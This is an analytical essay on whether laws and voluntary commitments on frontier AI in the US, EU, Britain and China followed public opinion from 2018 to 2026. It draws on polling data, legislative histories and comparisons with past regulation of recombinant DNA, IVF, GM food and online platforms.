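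Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the 2025 forum. Meta had also worked with Stanford on an earlier forum about chatbots, which *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers. Outside organisations vetted the briefing materials for the 2025 forum, which is a serious protection against bias in the answers but not against bias in the agenda. Participants in a forum on how agents should behave can give thoughtful advice on privacy settings without being asked whether companies should release the agents at all.

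Large changes of opinion at a deliberative event are hard to interpret without a representative sample and a control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability that advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. This fits the idea that views on unfamiliar technologies change easily, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on existential risk, and its starting median of 50 percent was far from typical.

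### From the survey to the legislature

An experiment with chatbots provides the clearest evidence on how much of an effect persists outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares two ways of arguing for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. In the first, 1,406 people had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th. In the second, an AI slipped similar arguments into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks, and the effect was small.

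Researchers pay survey participants to attend to an argument, while the public usually meets arguments in passing, if at all. News coverage of a bill on frontier AI is more like the eight weeks than the single conversation. The comparison is imperfect, since the subject of news coverage is not hidden and people discuss it, but it suggests that an argument with a 6-point effect in a survey would probably have a smaller effect as an equally long paragraph in a newspaper.

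Most survey experiments measure opinion within minutes of the treatment, and researchers who interview people again later often find that much of the effect has gone. A short-lived effect can still matter if a vote is close, but it cannot sustain public support for a regulator over ten years.

Real campaigns also have two sides, but the sides rarely have equal resources. Balanced briefings give each side the same space, so they show how people respond to the best arguments but not to the ones they are most likely to hear. Companies that would have to comply with a law can afford far more advertising than a university laboratory can. However, spending does not reliably win support. Monsanto's 1998 advertisements did not win over the British public.

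Few voters have spent a weekend on the Colorado act, and those who write to their legislators resemble the crowd at "GM Nation?" more than the 77 people in the small groups. A politician who follows a deliberative poll may be acting on what voters would think if they knew more, and then lose to an opponent who appeals to what they think now. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, is more hopeful. She concludes from three American cases that people are willing to take part in well-designed deliberations and to accept the results, though she sees difficulties with representativeness and accountability.

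Deliberation has affected law most directly where officials asked for it before deciding. The Cambridge council waited for its citizens' board, and the board's recommendations became an ordinance. In 2004, British ministers had their own field trials to rely on and approved a GM maize despite the hostile response to "GM Nation?".

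## Polls and laws on frontier AI, 2022–2026

Most Americans thought AI needed careful management years before they had used a chatbot. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that 82 percent of 2,000 adults surveyed in June 2018 held this view of AI or robots. A 2017 survey of European Union countries had similar results.

Every AI law since then has therefore come after a majority for regulation of some kind, and by dates alone all of them would count as following opinion. A better test is whether people had a view on the particular rule and cared about it, and what else the lawmakers were responding to. The main American polls and the main laws and commitments came in this order:

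| Date | American opinion | Laws and commitments |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 82% want AI or robots carefully managed | |
| April 2021 | | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | | China issues rules on AI-made media; ChatGPT comes out five days later |
| December 2022 | 38% more concerned than excited about AI | EU governments agree their position on the AI Act |
| August 2023 | 52% more concerned | China's rules on generative AI take effect |
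| December 2023 | | EU agrees the final AI Act |
| July 2025 | | US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | | California's frontier AI law |
| December 2025 | 60% want more regulation; 7% put AI among their top five issues | New York's frontier AI law; Trump's order against state AI laws |
| June–July 2026 | 52% more concerned | EU postpones part of the AI Act |
| September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too quickly; 16% put it in their top five | Bill to ban superintelligence; White House Accord |
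| October 2026 | 66% want more regulation; 21% put AI in their top five | |

### The steady majority for rules

Support for AI regulation was growing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an international survey in which support rose between 2020 and October 2022 from 57 to 66 percent in the United States and from 66 to 80 percent in Britain.

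Unease jumped afterwards. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who were more concerned:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
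| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. The national figure has stayed within two points since, but only because two age groups moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park emphasise the 13-point rise in concern among adults under 30 from 2023 to 2026, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points over the same period.

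The question is worded fairly carefully. Pew Research Center (2026) rotates the order of the first two answers and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. That last answer gave people without a strong feeling an easy way to say so, and 37 percent chose it in 2026, but about half the country still chose concern.

Americans' overall concern about AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, even as chatbot use grew. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent to 49 percent over that period, although a change in the question may account for some of the increase. Stockholm's drivers came to accept the congestion charge after living with it, but no comparable shift has happened with AI in the United States yet.

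Opinion on the pace of development is also steady. In February 2026, 63 percent of the 5,119 adults whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed for Pew said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64 percent among 2,140 adults polled by the Associated Press and NORC in late September. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. The share saying "too quickly" was still nearly the same, so the people in that majority do not seem to be guessing.

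Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports the largest majorities. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but few people would tell an interviewer otherwise. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. This second result is more useful because the question named a drawback. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, when the stated drawback was losing ground to foreign competitors.

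None of these questions is specifically about frontier AI. People asked about "AI" may be thinking of a chatbot, a deepfake or a program that sorts job applications, and a majority can favor regulating these without having a view on how a laboratory should test its most capable model.

### Interviewing the same people twice

Most of these polls question a new sample each time, so they cannot show whether individuals change their views. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel study by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, can show this because it reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July.

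In the first round, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68 percent said so in the second. Among people interviewed in both rounds, the average change was 3.4 points towards "too little", with a 95 percent range from −0.3 to +7.1, so the true change may have been zero.

The panel also provides a rough check on Converse's worry about non-attitudes. In his model, some people have fixed views and the rest guess. If both groups split evenly on a question, the correlation between answers in two interviews equals the share of people with fixed views, which was about 0.3 on his typical question. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation was 0.64 for people's expectations of AI's effect on the country, about as high as the 0.66 for how often they used AI, a question about their own behaviour.

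Americans therefore seem to hold firmer views on AI than Converse found on many older issues. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because his interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's only about four months. The 0.64 correlation also leaves out about 150 panel members, probably because they were unsure in at least one interview. Annenberg published no correlation for the regulation question, so some people may have switched sides in both directions without changing the total.

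Opposition to building new data centres nearby did rise sharply, from 49 to 61 percent. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), protesters were rallying in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

Those pauses are the most plausible recent case of AI policy following public demand, because they address a specific complaint from people who live near the building sites. But the two rounds of interviews do not show whether opposition rose before the states acted or partly because they acted. Data centres also have little to do with whether a model is safe.

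### Salience and the choice of regulator

The share of Americans who consider AI a top political priority has grown much more than the share who want more regulation of it. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research, a polling project that serves progressive campaigns, asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. No other issue Navigator tested grew as much in 2026. From December to October, the share wanting more regulation rose only from 60 to 66 percent.

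Navigator's sponsors have an interest in showing that voters want regulation, but that matters less for a trend in a repeated question than for a single result. The 66 percent is also in line with figures from pollsters who aren't serving a campaign. Because the question asks about "more" regulation, it measures demand relative to the regulation people think already exists, as in Wlezien's thermostat model.

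AI is still far from a leading issue. Even in October, 61 percent of Navigator's respondents chose inflation and 44 percent chose jobs and the economy. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. That poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety laws. The result is more believable because he would presumably have preferred a higher ranking.

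Trust in the government as a regulator changes with the party in power. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, the share had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats.

Voters do not yet strongly associate AI with either party. In Labow's report, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent said "about the same", a higher share than for any other policy in the survey.

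Which regulator people prefer also depends on the options they are given. Navigator let people choose up to three regulators, and 48 percent picked independent experts outside government and industry, while 33 percent picked a new federal agency. But when Harris asked about a *bipartisan* government agency, 74 percent of voters were in favour, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In the Annenberg panel's first round, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to, but a third were not sure.

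People have long wanted someone to control AI without having decided who. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey in which half of Americans could not or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed.

### Opinion outside the United States

Europeans give similar answers but are less alarmed. In 2025 YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain to choose between effective regulation and the free development of technology such as AI. YouGov's *European Political Monthly* found that 55 to 73 percent in each country put regulation first. Only 11 to 20 percent preferred free development, according to Euronews (2025). The British health technology site HTN cites a survey in which 80 percent of Europeans favoured careful regulation, close to Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 figure for Americans.

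In two studies with a combined 2,864 people in Germany and Spain, *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* (Vesely and Kim, 2024) found that the public also largely backed strict safety oversight of commercial AI research. Few other surveys come as close to the subject of frontier laws, which regulate developers more than the businesses that use their products.

Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Half of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said that AI was already harming society, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe. The continental countries, where this view was least common, have the broadest AI law.

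Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* chapter reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while anxiety also grew.

Trust in particular regulators is linked to political views in other countries too. In Poland, 61 percent of people who like the EU trust it to regulate AI, compared with 17 percent of those who don't, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

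### The European act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when Europeans favoured careful management of AI in general but few can have had an opinion on general-purpose models. The proposal came ahead of public opinion, and it did not cover those models.

The member states' governments had been drafting rules on general-purpose AI systems since late 2021. They adopted a common position covering such systems on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, so public opinion cannot have produced that text. The final duties on general-purpose models look more like a response to the public, because negotiators settled them after a year of excitement about ChatGPT.

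ChatGPT made the subject much more contentious. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for replacing the EU AI Act's binding duties on the underlying models with codes of conduct. All three worried about holding back European companies, and France also wanted to protect Mistral, a promising young developer. The binding duties survived, with the strictest reserved for the most capable models. This part of the act was at most partly a response to public opinion.

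The postponement of the rules on high-risk uses is easier to classify, because it went against the majority view in polls. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, within weeks of Euronews reporting that Europeans put regulation first, and it became law in July 2026. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, European leaders had adopted what YouGov calls a "regulation out, investment in" stance.

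Respondents in the seven countries chose between two general statements, and probably very few knew that the act had a timetable. Some might have accepted a delay if pollsters had explained the problem with the standards. The decision to delay seems unrelated to public opinion, and it benefited companies that had asked for it.

### California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

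A change in American opinion cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. In Pew's surveys, 51 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and 50 percent were in 2025. But SB 53 dropped the most contested requirements of SB 1047 and drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after his veto. Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates, endorsed the bill. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had prepared a solution that the governor could accept.

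SB 53 was compatible with what most people wanted, but that does not show it followed public opinion. Of the 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys, people expected AI to have the worst effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs, whereas SB 53 is mainly about rare catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Quinnipiac did find 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but that poll came a year after the law.

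New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. Bores sponsored it in the state assembly, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

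The law became weaker between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, even though public demand for regulation did not fall during that time. This suggests that public opinion was not driving the law's details.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

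The Senate's vote against the ban is weak evidence of responsiveness to public opinion. A majority of the public wanted more regulation, and the ban would have left less, but only 15 percent of the Annenberg panel wanted the states to take the lead. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had lobbied against the ban, and some senators feared that it would override state laws protecting children and musicians. Those officials had a stake in the matter regardless of public opinion.

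Someone can also want federal leadership and still object to a ban on state laws when Congress has passed nothing to replace them. The Annenberg question does not separate those two views, so either side would probably be wrong to claim the 52 percent as support.

The executive order went against the majority who wanted more regulation, although its supporters could say that it aimed at a single national rule. The federal bills on recombinant DNA and privacy had also stalled over preemption, so the dispute predates the debate over AI and does not depend much on public opinion of the technology.

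### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). The accord is soft law because its commitments are voluntary. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

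There is stronger evidence that the accord followed public opinion than that the state laws did. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues had risen from 11 to 16 percent in the month or so before the accord, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Labow. These conditions gave Trump a reason to be seen acting on AI.

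However, an outside event could explain both the rise in salience and the accord. Quinnipiac introduces its poll by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov also linked its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* to a week of warnings. The White House and the companies heard those warnings when voters did and could have acted on them directly. Without a record of the negotiations, nobody can separate the influence of the warnings from that of public opinion.

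The accord also falls short of what the public wanted. It is voluntary, while 86 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll supported requiring companies to meet independent standards. A voter who hears only that the companies have agreed to audits may not notice the difference.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, according to Reason (2026) in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

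A minority of the public supports something like this bill. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. The bill therefore goes further than most voters want, though in the direction they favor. If Congress passed it now, the law would lead opinion in the sense used here.

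People who want a stop may also want something more limited than a statutory ban. The stop in Quinnipiac's option ends when safety can be evaluated, while a ban lasts until Congress repeals it. The 47 percent support for slowing down is hard to turn into a bill, because the answer leaves out how much to slow down and who would enforce it.

### China

China regulated earlier than the United States and faster than Europe. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, its internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made text, images, audio and video. The regulator published a draft of broader rules on generative AI in April 2023. The final version, which took effect that August, was milder and exempted research and products that companies do not offer to the public.

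Nobody had measured public demand for the 2022 rules. They plainly came from officials, who already had a system of internet control to extend. The 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so the state was regulating AI partly to protect its influence over what the public thinks.

Polls in China are harder to interpret than polls in a democracy, because people may be reluctant to criticise government policy. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, but they had already lived under national rules for more than two years. Those rules may have shaped the preference or simply matched it.

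### How industry influences legislators

Companies try to influence what legislators think is possible, as well as how they vote. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants but elsewhere gives the total as 21 witnesses, so the industry's share was between about half and five-eighths.

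She coded the testimony in passages of a few lines and found that senators repeated three of the industry's themes. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

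Another theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal, discussing experts' calls for a pause, told the second hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen." A few months earlier, YouGov had found that about 60 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause. Senators' views about what was feasible seem to have mattered more than this public support.

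The last theme was national rivalry, the idea that American companies must stay ahead of China and that heavy regulation is un-American. IBM's representative asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses, not the technology itself. Large companies had made a similar argument in Brussels about the first draft of the AI Act.

Leach's study gives better evidence that senators and industry witnesses used the same language than that the witnesses influenced the senators. Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing, before Dally testified in the third, so he did not take it from Dally's testimony. Senators may also have believed in technological progress and competition with China long before they met these witnesses, and the study has no record of their earlier views. The witnesses also included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two researchers who had signed the public call for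 a pause. Leach openly criticizes the industry, which may have affected what she counted as an industry theme.

The bills provide more direct evidence. Companies had lobbied against the New York act, which lost its ban on dangerous releases after the legislature passed it. Gold notes that Bores, the act's sponsor, became a top target of AI industry money when he ran for Congress. He lost. Many things decide a congressional race, so his defeat does not prove that the money worked, but other legislators could still conclude that sponsoring a similar bill is risky.

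Some industry influence is less hostile to regulation. Anthropic's support probably made SB 53 easier to sign, and the White House Accord consists of promises the companies agreed to make. Industry affected how demanding the rules were more than whether governments acted. This is consistent with Gilens and Page's finding that organised groups matter beyond public preferences, since voters' views on the details are so vague.

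### How fast the technology moved

Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, give an idea of how quickly AI hacking ability is advancing. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended simulated company network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, which was hardened and had no planted way in, without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

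The institute ran the December tests with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to attack. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the same network, so within eight months the models the institute tested had progressed from its easier test to completing its hardest one.

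Between June 2025 and June 2026, a longer period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by two percentage points. Salience is the only measure of opinion here that changed nearly as fast as the models, and it changed after AI had become front-page news. It is also a poor measure of concern about hacking, since someone who ranks AI among their top five issues may be worried about their job.

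Legislation was slower still. Hochul signed the New York act four months before the first of the two tests, and it will take effect a month after the institute published the second. The European Commission proposed its rules on AI in hiring and credit in 2021, and after a postponement they will apply from December 2027. The White House Accord was the fastest, with a deadline for hiring auditors three months after the signing, but companies face no legal penalty for missing it.

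## How far the past cases can guide rules for frontier AI

If models can go from passing an easy hacking test to passing the hardest one in eight months, a law that takes years may come too late to matter. Earlier laws also took years, and some of them turned out well. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much we can learn about regulating software from the history of laws on embryos or soya.

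### Analogy as evidence

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is also hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. A past case can supply concepts, make it possible to discuss an ambitious idea, or give a warning. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson is that rivals will not sign an agreement that locks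 in the leader's advantage, which could be true of AI even if AI is nothing like uranium.

This defence works better for warnings than for recommendations. Anyone who proposes copying a successful rule has to show that whatever made it work is also present in AI. A single case can prove only that something is possible. The Cambridge board proved that nine lay people could master a technical dispute, but we can't tell from it how often such a board would succeed.

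The lesson also depends on which cases are chosen. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues in her 2024 book *AI Needs You* that democratic societies can steer AI, using the space race, IVF and the early internet as examples. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews her book alongside Waqar Zaidi's history of attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Both attempts failed, so a reader who started with Zaidi would probably expect less of governments.

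Even one case can support opposite lessons. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott conclude from GM food that governments should not regulate a new technology more strictly than older products with the same risks. They also quote an Intel executive who told Congress that GM products had reached the market before anyone paid enough attention to safety. The European record supports both lessons, because the 1990 directive singled out genetic engineering for special treatment but set no test for whether the food was safe to eat.

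### How long the law took

The table below shows the time from an event that drew attention to a technology to a binding rule. The last column shows the time to the same rule from a different starting point.

| Case | Trigger | Rule | Lag | Lag from another trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 16 months | 3 years from the June 1973 conference |
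| IVF, Britain | Louise Brown's birth, July 1978 | 1990 Act | 12 years | 6 years from the Warnock report |
| GM crops, Europe | First GM soya imports, autumn 1996 | Directive, April 1990 | 6½ years *early* | About 5 years from the start of the European Parliament's inquiry |
| GM food labels, Europe | First GM soya imports, autumn 1996 | Regulations, 2003 | About 7 years | About 4 years from the ministers' declarations |
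| Platforms, US | Prodigy ruling, May 1995 | Section 230, February 1996 | 9 months | Over 4 years from the CompuServe ruling |
| Platforms, Britain | Molly Russell's father speaks out, January 2019 | Online Safety Act, October 2023 | 4¾ years | 4½ years from the government's plans |
| Generative AI, China | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Rules take effect, August 2023 | About 9 months | 4 months from the first draft |
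| General-purpose AI, Europe | ChatGPT, November 2022 | AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | 20 months | Over 3 years from the Commission's proposal |
| Frontier AI, California | ChatGPT, November 2022 | SB 53, September 2025 | 34 months | 12 months from the veto of SB 1047 |

The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took the agency's money, so the 16-month figure makes the United States look quicker to regulate than it was. Section 230 limits lawsuits against platforms rather than restricting the platforms, so a comparison of how soon the law restrained anyone would have to leave out its row.

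The length of a lag can depend more on where the count starts than on anything a legislature does. Britain's IVF law took 21 years counting from Edwards's report of fertilising human eggs, but six counting from Warnock's report. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* counts from the first birth to the report, which also gives six years, and finds it extraordinary that a system with such early foundations has lasted so well. Someone can therefore make law look slow by counting from the laboratory work, or quick by counting from the scandal.

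The best trigger for judging whether law came before public opinion is the moment when most people first heard of the technology. The release of ChatGPT is a reasonable choice, and all three AI rules came after it. But California's SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic misuse. If the trigger is instead the first time a model took over the UK AI Security Institute's small simulated network, in April 2026, SB 53 came about half a year before it.

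The table also leaves out cases where no law was passed. The United States has not passed a statute licensing embryo research in the 48 years since Louise Brown's birth, and it has no general federal privacy law. An average of the lags in the table would therefore make governments look faster than they are.

A year of delay also matters more in some fields than in others. Twelve years of delay did little harm to how well Britain's embryo law fit the science, because no scientist could reach its 14-day limit until 2016. The 16 months the NIH needed would be twice as long as AI took to go from the institute's easier test to its hardest.

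### Five features compared

Lags say little about whether a remedy would transfer. That depends on features of the technology that gave regulators or the public some leverage.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | IVF, 1980s | GM food, 1996 | Platforms, 1996 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone contain it? | Yes, in laboratories | Yes, in clinics | Poorly, once exporters mix crops | Poorly | Before release, partly; after release, poorly |
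| Are the beneficiaries visible? | Not yet | Very | Hardly, to shoppers | Yes | Yes, for everyday uses |
| Can consumers refuse it? | Nothing to buy | Yes | Only with labels | Yes, at first | A chatbot, yes; someone else's use, no |
| Is there an installed industry? | Almost none | A few clinics | Large seed companies | Small | Very large |
| How fast does it change? | Fast | Slowly | Slowly | Fast | Very fast |

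Frontier AI does not match any one past case. Its industry resembles that of the platforms twenty years after Section 230, but its concentration in a few organisations is closer to recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a federal bill on frontier AI, refers to a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

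The most important difference between the past cases and frontier AI is probably containment. The NIH could require sealed rooms for recombinant DNA research, and Britain could license IVF clinics. Chesterman contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide, with AI weapons, which are likely to be neither. His point is strongest for models that anyone can copy. It is weaker for training the most capable models, which takes computing on a scale that few organisations can afford. A licence modelled on IVF would have to apply before a model's release, because regulators would have no equivalent of a clinic to inspect afterwards.

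Consumers' refusal to buy GM food was the main influence on Europe's GM dispute, but refusing to use frontier AI can't have the same effect. A patient who never uses a chatbot can still be harmed when someone else uses one to attack the hospital. Consumer pressure may therefore improve privacy settings or children's safety without reducing the most serious risks.

Visible benefits help a technology survive but do not determine how strict its rules should be. Of the past cases, IVF had the most visible beneficiaries, and Britain still required licences for it.

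### Waiting, and leaving it to experts

Hardly anyone says outright that governments should wait until the public has made up its mind. Those who call for delay usually want better evidence or a single national rule. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads" that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the United States, over 130 of them in New York. He warned that a costly patchwork of laws would hurt the country in its rivalry with China. His argument is more about who should legislate than when. Britain's former prime minister Rishi Sunak came closer to a case for waiting with what Gilbert + Tobin's *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation* calls a "no AI legislation yet" approach. The Labour government that followed promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

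Americans have had a settled wish for rules since at least 2018, but they may never settle on a view about audit standards for model developers, since most people have no reason to form one. The case for waiting therefore has to rest on missing evidence. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) responds by proposing that insurers be required to price the most severe AI risks, as the US government has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The resulting figures would be rough, but legislators who wait are also relying on an estimate that waiting will do little harm.

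A second group would let experts write non-binding rules first. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, argue that Asilomar's voluntary safeguards had already spread by the time formal rules arrived, which made compliance easier, and that light regulation helped the internet to grow. The dates don't fit the first claim well. The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules within about a day, so almost from the start, scientists who ignored the safeguards risked losing their grants. AI companies pay for their own research, as the drug companies did, and no agency can threaten their funding. Kulothungan and colleagues themselves mention the market concentration and moderation problems that followed on the internet.

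Soft rules do have one real advantage, which is that experts can correct them as quickly as the NIH did.

### A Warnock commission for AI

Verity Harding finds the closest parallel to today's worries about AI in the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s, when people feared corporate influence, an unknown future and a change in what it means to be human. She credits Britain with setting careful boundaries and seeking consensus. Chesterman replies that she "over-eggs it somewhat" when she calls the IVF legislation the century's most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation. Fertility treatment had an unusually clear purpose, to let infertile couples have a child, which made it easier to debate and to draw red lines beyond that purpose, while AI has no single purpose. He also notes how much her account depends on the personal qualities of Warnock and Margaret Thatcher, which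 a government can't reproduce by appointing a committee.

His objection seems right about the scope of the comparison. It is weaker against a commission on one narrow question, such as whether companies may release a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The purpose of that rule is as clear as it was for embryos, but where to draw the line is harder to measure because a model has no equivalent of the primitive streak.

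Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a different Harding, put the idea to the British government in January 2026. She told the House of Lords that Warnock's team had managed to "settle public opinion" on what ought to be done, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). She wants ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to do the same for AI, because the AI Security Institute studies what models do but not what they should do.

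MPs voted for Powell's bill seven months after Warnock reported, which contradicts her on the first point. Warnock's committee gave Parliament a workable compromise, but it took six more years to become acceptable.

Commissions can be slow, but Britain has a recent example of a quick one. The government launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and it made its recommendations about a year later, which the medicines regulator published in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA). The Warnock committee took two years. However, acting on recommendations takes longer than making them, and the healthcare commission was advising a regulator that already existed.

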